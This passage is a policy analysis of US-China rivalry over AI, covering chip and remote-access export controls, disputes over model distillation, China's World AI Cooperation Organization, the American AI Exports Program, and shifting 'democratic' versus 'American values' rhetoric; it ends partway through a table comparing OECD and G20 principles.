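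The November rule gives this claim some support. It controls data centres only above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which are rated at about 15,800 units each. A bank could run a customer service system on far less. The bureau also exempts AI used only to filter or recommend products and content on shopping sites and social media, though not generative AI, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *EUA restringem exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026).

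But the control depends mostly on who the customer is. It covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or any country under an American arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's note, lists China, Iran and North Korea among these countries, but also Haiti, Afghanistan and the Central African Republic. A rule that targeted dangerous uses would not need to put a Haitian hospital group in the same category as a Chinese weapons laboratory, even if a Haitian company is unlikely to want to rent 760 advanced chips soon. Washington would answer that it can verify a company's headquarters but not what the company does with a model.

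### From the chip rules of 2022 to remote access

The Biden administration introduced the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips and computers containing them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), and the original rule's title also named supercomputers and semiconductor manufacturing as uses. China challenged the controls at the World Trade Organization that December. The United States replied that the WTO was not the place to settle national security questions.

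A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the rules, saying it aimed to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make those "critical for military advantage". The justification is still security, but the rules affect Chinese industry as well as the Chinese army, because a country that can't make advanced chips can't make them for civilian use either.

The December 2024 rules are harder to fit into the American framing. They were "aimed at delaying China's development of advanced AI" and at impairing China's own semiconductor industry, according to *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. The firm adds that the bureau considered both areas a substantial risk to national security. But if the summary is right, the rules were meant to protect security by delaying China's development, and the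 claim that the controls are "not aimed at development" is hard to defend. A more candid American argument, which some Americans do make, would be that advanced AI is itself a source of military power, so slowing its development in China is justified.

In January 2025, Biden's officials extended export controls beyond adversaries with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system with different tiers of countries. That May, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The administration formally rescinded most of the rule in November 2026, which supports its claim to prefer narrower controls.

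In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, which existing rules had kept out of China, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department adopted case-by-case review of licences, with conditions on security and testing. Supporters of the sales argued that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware, and conditions on buyers are consistent with a policy aimed at how chips are used. But the 25 percent share is hard to reconcile with the security argument for export controls, because taking a share of the revenue does not make a dangerous sale safer.

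Chinese officials had a mixed response to the offer. Reuters reported in January that customs authorities had told agents the H200 was not permitted into the country, and later that month that Beijing had approved some purchases. A government may want the right to buy foreign chips and still prefer that its companies buy domestic ones. But the restrictions weaken the idea that access to American chips is essential to China's development, or at least that Beijing always treats it that way.

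The rule of 16 November 2026 extended the controls from buying chips to renting them in data centres abroad. For years the bureau had advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules. It had also supported a bill in Congress to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the bill, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The administration then issued the rule without the law. This gives some support to the Chinese charge that Washington stretches its controls, though it doesn't prove that the rule is unlawful.

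Beijing answered the next day. Washington "keeps overstretching the concept of national security", the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. He called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the application of one country's law to people and companies in another. The second charge is the strongest part of his reply because, as Morrison Foerster notes, the control can apply to a change of use after the original export, even if whoever now holds the chip had no part in that transaction.

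Guo also accused the United States of interfering in China's trade with other countries and unjustifiably suppressing its high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said the measures deviated from the consensus between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In these accounts, the ministries complained about harm to Chinese companies, global supply chains and an understanding between the two leaders, but neither appealed to an equal right of all countries to develop AI. China seems to invoke that right in documents for the developing world and to use the language of trade and national interest in disputes with Washington.

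American politicians have also departed from their government's official justification for the controls. In a 2026 press release, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said the best chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" and that the rule would help protect America's lead in the AI race. He speaks for a committee rather than the administration, but the White House had already described AI as a race for dominance in its 2025 plan. Together, the two statements give readers in Beijing good reason to think that the controls are meant to keep China behind.

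### Distillation

Export controls can, at least in principle, stop chips at a border, but a model's outputs are harder to control. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which gives the new model some of the older one's abilities at much lower cost. AI companies routinely distill their own models. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

In February 2026 the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of running more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Kratsios raised the issue for the White House in April, describing industrial-scale campaigns, mainly from China, to extract the abilities of American models. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless.

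The United States frames distillation as theft, and this argument is stronger than its argument about chips. A company that opens false accounts to get around a seller's terms is deceiving the seller, not exercising a right to develop AI. Distillation could also undo the chip controls, because it lets a developer with limited computing power use the results of someone else's expensive training. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in this claim, and outsiders cannot easily check its figures.

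The Chinese position has a reasonable core too. In the Initiative, the ministry calls on countries to "share AI knowledge" and make AI technologies available under open-source terms, and several Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download. On this view, knowledge should spread when that does its owner little harm. American companies trained their own models on huge amounts of other people's writing, often without asking, so not everyone sympathizes with their complaints about copying. But sharing is something the owner of the knowledge does. In the Initiative, the ministry opposes theft only in connection with personal data, and it does not address whether a developer may take what a competitor has declined to share.

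### What third countries have said

Along with the control on data centres, the November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where Washington sees a high risk of diversion to China. All five are trading nations that have no dispute with the United States over AI, so their reactions help test both the American and Chinese framings.

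In a joint statement on 17 November, Singapore's trade and digital ministries said that Singapore does not condone companies using their association with it to get around other countries' laws, including export controls, and that it would protect access to advanced chips for "legitimate companies operating here" (CNA, *Singapore assessing impact of new US chip export controls*). By the next day, Singapore and the United States had agreed to follow up on arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology (CNA, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*, 2026). Singapore treats the controls as a foreign law to be respected and does not say whether they are justified.

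Malaysia's ministers have been more openly compliant. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, sought clarification from Washington and planned to notify 117 approved data centre projects once it officially set out its requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" on 25 November, referring to whatever rules the relevant country sets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Malaysia also plans to make data centres declare AI chips that are subject to American controls, The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* reported, so an American list would determine what Malaysian companies have to disclose under Malaysian law.

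The curbs could slow development in Malaysia, a country that Washington does not call an adversary. The bank CIMB estimated that they might take 0.19 percentage points off Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 in a worst case, where data centres are disrupted for six months and a quarter of the capacity under construction is postponed. That would be a modest loss for a country whose economy grew 5.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

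Companies with an American parent don't need the new licence in these five countries if they send monthly reports. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore import chips without a licence, while its Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. Washington can correctly say that it knows its own companies better and can punish them more easily. But the exemption is also the rule's clearest case of unequal rights to develop AI, and it supports China's argument better than most of the examples Chinese spokespeople used.

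Neither Singapore nor Malaysia made that argument in public, but this doesn't mean they agree with Washington. Governments hoping for licences have a reason to avoid criticising the United States openly. When the bureau reviews applications for Brazil, it will consider how far the Brazilian authorities cooperate with the United States, according to Diario de Pernambuco. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls on other chips.

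Unnamed Brazilian officials said Brazil could negotiate with Washington or contest the rules, though the matter had not yet caused much concern in the government, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips*. They also acknowledged the extent of US control over the supply of these chips. In *Entre Washington e Pequim*, a column in the business magazine Exame, Antonelli (2026) accepts the American premise that no country has to hand strategic technology to its adversaries, but objects that Brazil's decisions about its own infrastructure now depend on a foreign power's permission.

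## AI as a global public good and the rival offers to other countries

Countries that can't make their own advanced chips or models have two offers. Chinese diplomats promise to make AI "an international public good", with open-source models, training courses and a new organisation in Shanghai. American officials offer to sell partners a complete package of American technology and bar adversaries from buying it. Economists use "public good" as a technical term rather than as praise, and their meaning fits some parts of AI much better than others.

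### What economists mean by a public good

The American economist Paul Samuelson gave the standard definition of a public good in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954): a good that one person can consume without leaving less for anyone else. Economists later added the condition that nobody can be shut out. The light from a lighthouse meets both conditions, and a loaf of bread meets neither. A cinema with empty seats meets only the first, because another viewer takes nothing from the others, but the owner can turn away people without tickets. The economist James Buchanan analysed such cases in *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965), and economists now call them club goods.

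| Part of AI | Does one user leave less for others? | Can the supplier shut people out? | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published model weights | No | Hardly, once copies have spread | Public good |
| Paid access to a model over the internet | Only when servers are busy | Yes | Club good |
| Computing power | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| Published safety research | No | No | Public good |
| Technical standards | No, and more users often make a standard more useful | Sometimes, through patents, fees or membership | Public good with some club features |

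Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't recall the copies, though it can keep its next model private. A provider that sells access can cut users off, as OpenAI did in July 2024 when it blocked developers in China from its service.

Running a model with free weights still requires expensive hardware. DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese model that attracted worldwide attention in January 2025, has 671 billion weights. At one byte each they take up 671 gigabytes, and one Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need five chips. An operator would in practice want a server with eight, which costs several hundred thousand dollars. DeepSeek also released much smaller versions that run on a laptop, but they are less capable. The public good is therefore of limited use to a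 poor country without computing power, which is a private good.

Samuelson's theory also explains why markets supply too little of a public good. At the efficient level, the benefit of one more unit, added up over everyone who enjoys it, equals its cost:

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MB₁ is the marginal benefit to the first user, and so on, and MC is the marginal cost. Suppose a model costs 100 to build and is worth 15 to each of ten countries. It is worth building because together they would gain 150, but no country would spend 100 to gain 15. A country will pay for it alone only if it gains more than 100 itself, perhaps through sales or influence abroad. So any government or company that gives away a public good on a large scale probably has private reasons too.

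### The Chinese diplomatic usage

Xi Jinping proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization at the APEC leaders' meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November 2025. He said it should help make AI a "public good for the international community", as Reuters translated it. Trump had met Xi in nearby Busan two days earlier and had already left South Korea.

In Chinese diplomacy, "global public good" means something like "a benefit that China helps make widely available". The term can't literally apply to AI as a whole, because chips are private goods. Xi used it in the looser sense in May 2020, when he promised that Chinese Covid-19 vaccines would be a global public good and explained that this meant making them accessible and affordable in developing countries. Vaccine doses are also private goods, since each can be given to only one person, and China later sold most of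 the doses it sent abroad.

There are two serious arguments for the looser usage. Once a developer has paid to train a model, another copy costs almost nothing, so keeping it from poor countries wastes a benefit they could have had. And if AI will affect everyone, everyone has a claim to help write its rules. Guterres made the second point in Shanghai in July 2026, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

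China's offer has three main parts. The first is open models, which companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba develop and release. Of the three, these come closest to economists' definition of a public good, though the Chinese government can take only part of the credit for them.

The second is the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, which Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented at the UN in September 2024, two months after the General Assembly adopted China's resolution on the same subject. Capacity building means helping poorer countries with computing power, skills, data and institutions. Wang's plan covers digital infrastructure, the use of AI in industry, training, data and safety. Its promise that is easiest to check is that China would run ten training programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025. That is a modest commitment, and a place on a course is a private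 good, but trained officials can teach others.

A network of AI training and cooperation centres on several continents followed in July 2026. It launched at the World Trade Organization's headquarters in Geneva with UN support, and a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai helped develop it (Zong, 2026, *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building*).

### The Shanghai meeting and the World AI Cooperation Organization

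The third part is the organisation Xi had promoted in Gyeongju. China first proposed it in July 2025. Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before the city's annual World AI Conference opened.

The agreement sets up an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. It will follow the purposes of the UN Charter and aim for AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Its objectives include wider access to AI technologies and services, as the RCC, an association of post-Soviet communications authorities, reported in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). The Russian business site Klerk.ru reports in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области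 ИИ* that members will exchange technology, coordinate national strategies and run joint research and education projects. None of these aims obliges members to provide AI models or chips.

Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam also signed the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization on 30 and 31 July, according to CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first to ratify and that there were 38 founding members, about a fifth of the UN's membership. He also said China would keep working to get the organisation running, as 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported for Xinhua in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. So the organisation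 was not yet fully operating in early November, although Xi had announced its creation in July.

Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. The date the agreement itself takes effect is less clear. Klerk.ru gives 26 November 2026, but it lists the same date for the Russian decree, so it may have confused the two.

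The 29 founding signatories included Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, but also Brazil, and ten were African, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). None belonged to the G7 or the European Union, according to The Business Times' *Waico*, and neither did any of the eight countries that signed at the end of July. Indonesia and Malaysia were also founding signatories. They and Brazil are three of the five countries covered by Washington's November chip licences, so some of the countries America wants as customers have also accepted China's invitation.

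China has since invited its rivals to join Waico as well. Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*, citing the Brussels outlet Rapporteur, reports that China asked the European Commission to join. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reports that Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, invited the United States in November 2026. An organisation that keeps its courses and projects for members is a club in Buchanan's sense, even if anyone may apply. China's case for calling Waico a public good would be stronger if the organisation also published what its members produce.

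The conference ran from 17 to 20 July and drew representatives of 102 countries and international organisations. It produced two action plans, one on cooperation and development and one on ethics, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). Xi opened the conference in person for the first time. He called for a just system of global AI governance and warned against stretching the concept of national security.

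The conference also issued a Chair's Statement. Such statements normally need no signatures, so this one is better evidence of the host's views than of the guests'. The Chinese chair called for urgent action on "uneven distribution of resources and unfair distribution of power" and for more weight on capacity building in AI governance, according to Beijing Review's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting* (2026). The statement's proposals cover company-led, market-driven innovation, the use of AI across industries and households, open source, data and sustainable AI.

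The passage on open source is more cautious than China's earlier wording. In 2023 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called for AI technologies to be "available to the public under open-source terms". The chair in 2026 called open source a vital path to inclusive AI, but wanted countries to encourage it "in a responsible manner", to "respect the independent choices of enterprises" and to protect intellectual property. This wording is consistent with a company keeping its best model private, as Alibaba did in September 2025 when it offered its largest model, Qwen3-Max, only through its own paid service.

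### The American AI Exports Program

On 23 July 2025, the day the White House published its AI Action Plan, Trump also signed Executive Order 14320 on exporting the American "AI technology stack". He ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program and invite groups of companies to propose full-stack packages. A package has to contain five layers:

1. chips, servers, data storage, cloud services and networking
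2. systems for preparing and labelling data
3. AI models
4. measures to keep the models secure
5. applications for particular uses, such as farming, health care or education

Each group names the countries it wants to sell to, explains who will build, own and run the data centres, and lists the federal help it wants. The Commerce Department chooses among the proposals after consulting other departments. The winners can seek government loans, loan guarantees, equity investment, political risk insurance and technical help, but they must still obey export controls. In New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios added a scheme to include partner countries' AI companies in the packages, and a Tech Corps of volunteers to help put AI to use abroad.

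The chips in such a package are private goods that the buyer pays for. The shared benefits, such as access to the models, federal financing and quicker licences, are closer to club goods, because many partners can use them at once and Washington decides who qualifies. Buchanan's theory also helps explain why Washington limits membership. In his model, a club admits members until the next one would add more crowding than benefit. For American officials, the equivalent of crowding is the risk that chips or models leak to China, so they want more customers, but only ones they trust.

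This arrangement is a defensible way to share a dangerous technology. If advanced AI is partly a military asset, shutting out adversaries is the purpose, and partners get equipment that could never be supplied as a pure public good. But the poorest countries are unlikely to be the customers these companies most want, and loans help only buyers who can repay them.

### Price, conditions, dependence and voice

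Open Chinese models are free to download but not necessarily the cheapest to use. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. One American model did similar work for 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best. The center has an interest in the result, but a model that needs more computing power per task can indeed cost more overall even if its weights are free. The American side also has much more hardware to sell. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, most of which would stay in China.

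DeepSeek's licence lets anyone use, change and sell R1 with almost no conditions. China is more selective about in-person help, which its foreign aid rules direct mainly to developing countries that have diplomatic relations with Beijing. This leaves out the dozen or so governments that recognise Taiwan. The United States sets more conditions, which cover security, reporting and who may use its chips. It also discourages countries from accepting China's offer. The Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export controls, so a country that chooses those chips risks American penalties.

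A government that runs an open model on its own machines depends on nobody for that model, although it still relies on others for better ones. A government that buys an American package depends on its suppliers for spare parts, updates and licences, as would one that rented Alibaba's or Huawei's cloud. Whether a country rents or owns its AI therefore affects its dependence more than whether the supplier is Chinese or American.

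China's offer gives other countries more say in the rules, at least on paper. Members of the Shanghai organisation can take part in its decisions as states, while buyers of American packages can only bargain over their own contracts. The closest American equivalent, Pax Silica, covers only supply chains and is limited to chosen partners. The European Commission joined it on behalf of the whole EU, Zerkalo.az reported. In practice, members of the Shanghai organisation may find it hard to outvote or even contradict China, which proposed and hosts the organisation, keeps the official copy of its agreement, and is far ahead of most other members in AI.

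### What the uptake figures show

Open Chinese models have spread quickly. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8 percent for American developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that downloads of DeepSeek models rose nearly 1,000 percent after January 2025. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly and one download can serve many people or none.

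In a January 2026 report on AI adoption, Microsoft estimated that DeepSeek's share of chatbot use outside China was highest in Belarus, at 56 percent, followed by Cuba at 49 percent and Russia at 43 percent. It estimated a share of around 18 percent in Ethiopia. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek, but the pattern is plausible because American companies restrict or don't offer their services in Belarus, Cuba and Russia. Many people there may have used DeepSeek because they had few alternatives. That supports China's claim to serve people whom others exclude, though it's weaker evidence that users with a free choice would prefer Chinese models.

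Figures for the American side mostly measure sales. The billion users of American platforms whom Kratsios cited in New Delhi were the companies' customers, many of them since before the export programme existed. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or their equivalent, to each of two Gulf companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. This is a large amount of computing power, but both buyers are wealthy, so the approvals are little guide to what poorer partners can expect.

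Singapore uses AI technology from both the United States and China. AI Singapore, a national programme, announced in November 2025 that it had built a new version of its Southeast Asian language model on Alibaba's Qwen, after earlier work with American open models. Singapore's government was also seeking continued access to American chips in late 2026. Many members of the Shanghai organisation lack the engineers and money that Singapore has to combine American and Chinese technology.

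### Market-building and dependence

Critics often say that China offers AI as a public good to win markets. Free models make developers familiar with Chinese technology, and some will later pay for Chinese cloud services. China's core AI industry was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025, according to Xinhua, and it needs customers abroad. In Shanghai, the chair advocated a "token economy", one built on the units of text that language models process and that companies usually charge for.

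China's defenders can accept most of this. A harbour company may build a lighthouse to attract ships, but the light still helps every ship that passes. Samuelson's theory suggests that people often supply public goods for private motives. American officials also have little basis for complaint. Their own AI Action Plan encourages open models because these could become global standards and so have "geostrategic value".

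The criticism is stronger as a warning about the future. A company that gives models away to win customers may stop once it has them, as Alibaba's decision on Qwen3-Max suggests. Nothing in the Shanghai organisation's stated aims would prevent this. Users would keep the models they already had, but these would gradually become outdated.

A similar criticism of the American package is that it replaces dependence on adversaries with dependence on the United States. Chips wear out and become obsolete within several years, and software written for one company's chips is costly to move to another's. A country that runs its hospitals and tax offices on the package would find it hard to switch.

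Supporters of the package can reply that a country without any data centre already depends on whoever sells it finished AI services, and that buying capacity gives it more choices. The programme also allows several groups of companies to compete, and a contract can give the buyer legal remedies that a free download lacks. These are good replies to concerns about the companies, but they don't protect the buyer from new American rules like November's limits on renting out chips, because a company can't promise to ignore an export control.

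A buyer that negotiates the right to run any model on the hardware can reduce its dependence on American models, though not on American chips. It could then use Qwen in an American-built data centre and switch if a better model appeared. Washington would have to decide whether to accept this, since one aim of the programme is to get other countries to use American models.

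## Democratic values and the objection to ideological lines

The United States offers its AI packages to partners it trusts. From 2019 to 2024, American officials often described such partners as democracies and put the phrase "democratic values" into joint statements, coalitions and a treaty. Since January 2025, the White House has written mostly about "American values". Chinese officials object to sorting countries by their political systems, which they call drawing "ideological lines".

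"Democratic values" can stand for three separate claims:

- Developers should build and run AI in ways that respect people's rights and don't damage public life.
- Democracies should write the rules for AI.
- Only democracies, or countries that share their values, should be able to buy the most advanced AI.

A government can make one of these claims without the others. For example, a one-party state might ban biased hiring software, and a democracy might sell chips to an absolute monarchy.

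### The phrase from 2019 to 2024

The OECD adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI in Paris on 22 May 2019, with the approval of 42 countries. In *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles*, written for the US Commerce Department, Alexander (2019) said the standard would promote responsible AI "while ensuring respect for democratic values".

The phrase "democratic values" comes from principle 1.2 of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The *Recommendation* asks "AI actors", who include anyone deploying or operating AI, to respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". It lists these as freedom, dignity, autonomy, privacy, non-discrimination, equality, diversity, fairness, social justice and labour rights, and leaves out elections, opposition parties and independent courts. The principle is a fairly mild claim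 about how to build and use AI.

Kratsios, who was already advising Trump on technology, gave a different list of democratic principles. In a speech that week, which the American database LittleSis reproduces, he included respect for intellectual property and "free, fair, and reciprocal markets." The United States was then fighting a trade war with China over both issues. Kratsios also addressed who writes the rules, saying that "America and likeminded democracies of the world" were committing to common principles, according to an archived page from the first Trump White House.

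A year later Kratsios made that claim explicit. As the United States was joining the Global Partnership on AI, a research and policy group that France and Canada had started, he told Fox News that China "will not be able to join" because it did not meet the group's principles. As evidence, he said the Chinese authorities used AI to find and punish people who criticised their response to the pandemic.

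President Biden's officials kept the phrase and used it more widely. In September 2021 the United States and the European Union promised AI that respects "universal human rights and shared democratic values", and they criticised authoritarian governments for experimenting with social scoring. That December, at Biden's first Summit for Democracy, the United States joined Australia, Denmark and Norway in an initiative to block sales of surveillance technology to governments that would use it to abuse human rights.

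The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, brought the phrase "democratic values" into the debate on generative AI. At Hiroshima in May 2023, its leaders set a goal of "trustworthy AI, in line with our shared democratic values" (G7, 2023). On 30 October, the day Biden signed his executive order, they published a voluntary code of conduct for companies and the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*. The latter tells developers not to deploy advanced AI in a way that "undermines democratic values", in the same sentence that warns against helping terrorists. But its eleven principles cover topics such as testing, incident reports, security and watermarks, and a developer in any country could adopt them. Despite their shared values, G7 members also did not adopt shared laws. CSIS's *The Path to Trustworthy AI* notes that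 their approaches ranged from strict, comprehensive laws to guidelines for particular sectors.

The high point came in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, when the United States signed a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, calls it the first legally binding treaty of its kind. The American government said the convention set "a shared baseline for rights-respecting AI activities by governments" (Public, 2024). "Democracy" has a much more definite meaning in the convention than in the OECD text, because parties must protect the separation of powers, judicial independence and people's ability to take part in public debate. However, parties may exempt national security, and the convention does not bind a state until it ratifies.

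### "American values" since January 2025

In Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), signed on 23 January 2025, Trump called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In Paris that February, Vance warned against partnerships with authoritarian regimes. The White House's AI Action Plan, released in July, included a heading on protecting "Free Speech and American Values" and a call for open models "founded on American values". Its diplomacy section does not contain the words "democracy" or "democratic", though it directs officials to "counter authoritarian influence" in international bodies.

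The G7's wording moved in the same direction. In October 2023, the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023) opened with the need to protect "the rule of law and democratic values". The G7 leaders' statement of 17 June 2025 opened with prosperity, adoption and "our national security" (G7, 2025).

The first Trump White House had also wanted AI to reflect "fundamental American values", but it counted human rights, the rule of law and privacy among them and presented the OECD principles as common ground with other democracies. In 2025 the administration emphasized free speech and keeping certain ideas out of AI. On the day he released the plan, Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". In it he says language models should be neutral, nonpartisan tools, as Computer Weekly reported, and he treats diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma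 to keep out of the models federal agencies buy.

So it is misleading to date the change simply to the move from a Democratic to a Republican president. Kratsios spoke for the "likeminded democracies" in 2019 and signed the introduction to the 2025 plan. The change was in whose values counted and who might threaten them. The plan complains that too many international efforts, including those of the G7 and the OECD, involve "codes of conduct" promoting "cultural agendas that do not align with American values". It doesn't name the Hiroshima code, which fits the description and which the American government had helped to write less than two years earlier. The Hiroshima process continued. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that published the first reports under it in April 2025, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page from the American policy centre CAIDP.

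There is a reasonable argument for replacing "democratic values" with "American values." The older phrase had become vague enough to cover nearly anything a committee wanted, including rules that many American voters had never accepted. A government answers to its own citizens, so it should be open about whose values it is promoting. But other countries can't sign up to American values. A Brazilian or Japanese minister can claim democratic values as her own, but she can only decide whether to buy AI built on American ones. Chatham House presumed that the purpose of open models with American values was to get other countries to choose them over Chinese models.

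By 2026, talk of trust had largely replaced talk of values. At the G7 summit in Evian that June, leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models (techpartner.news, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026). The warning about AI's effect on democratic societies came from the French president, Emmanuel Macron (DPA, *Macron calls for global AI rules, warns of risks to democracies*, 2026).

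### "Common values of humanity"

China responds in the 2023 Initiative, where its Ministry of Foreign Affairs opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". The ministry also asks countries to align AI with "humanity's common values of peace, development, equity, justice, democracy, and freedom".

Xi had used this list of six at the UN General Assembly in 2015. The party distinguishes it sharply from the Western idea of universal values, though the two sound similar. A 2013 internal party circular known as Document No. 9 named the promotion of "universal values" as a threat to the party's rule. In official usage, humanity shares the goals, but each country decides for itself what they require. In December 2021, days before Biden's Summit for Democracy, the Chinese government published a white paper that called China a democracy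 and denied that there is any single model of one. "Democracy" in the Initiative therefore doesn't commit anyone to competitive elections.

The ministry also calls for a "people-centered" approach. Chinese writers use the same phrase, *yiren weiben* (以人为本), to translate the OECD's "human-centred", so the two sides can look closer in translation than they are. OECD governments explain the idea mainly through things an individual can claim, such as privacy, dignity and autonomy. The Chinese ministry explains it through "the wellbeing of humanity", on condition of "ensuring social security and respecting the rights and interests of humanity". "Social security" here means public safety and order, not pensions. The rights belong to humanity as a whole, and nobody can sue a government on humanity's behalf.

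At its strongest, the Chinese objection goes like this:

1. Nearly every government claims to serve its people, and no neutral authority decides which ones are democracies.
2. In practice Washington decides, and it is a competitor with chips and models to sell.
3. People in undemocratic countries need medicine, schooling and jobs as much as anyone else. Cutting off their country's AI punishes them for a government they may not have chosen.
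4. Any conditions on cooperation should therefore concern what a state does with AI and not what kind of state it is.

The third step is the most persuasive, and it deserves serious attention from people who care about human rights. The fourth is harder for Beijing to accept than it appears, because a test of conduct would cover the use of AI to track critics, which Kratsios criticized in 2020.

The ministry's objection is also narrower than it seems, because it is to groups formed "to obstruct" others. The OECD's standard doesn't fit that description, since the governments behind it invited non-member countries to adhere. The Global Partnership did exclude China, but it was a forum for research and policy, and the exclusion did not stop any Chinese company from building a model. The objection applies far better to American chip controls.

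China draws ideological lines at home too. Rules that took effect in August 2023, two months before the Initiative, require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Chinese developers release models that people download everywhere, which weakens any defense a Chinese official could make that these rules apply only inside China. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as American ones did. The center was following an instruction in the Action Plan to test Chinese models for "Communist Party talking points", though that doesn't make the result wrong.

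### What China accepted at the G20

A non-democratic state can accept much of the claim about building AI, because most of the OECD's list (privacy, fairness, non-discrimination) does not threaten its hold on power. It could not sign the Council of Europe's version in good faith, because that would commit it to independent courts and open public debate. It can tolerate a group of democracies writing rules for its own members, but it has no reason to accept those rules as binding on itself. A monarchy friendly to Washington can accept a values test for buying AI as long as nobody applies it strictly, but China can't expect the same leniency.

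The G20, whose members include China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, took up AI principles in June 2019. As its ministers met in Japan, The Japan Times (2019) pointed out that China and Russia had not signed up to the OECD principles. A day later the ministers agreed on the G20 AI Principles (2019), which draw on the OECD's, according to a footnote. The leaders welcomed them in Osaka at the end of the month.

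| Element | OECD, 22 May 2019 | G20, 9 June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| "Rule of law, human rights and democratic values" | In principle 1.2 | Kept word for word |
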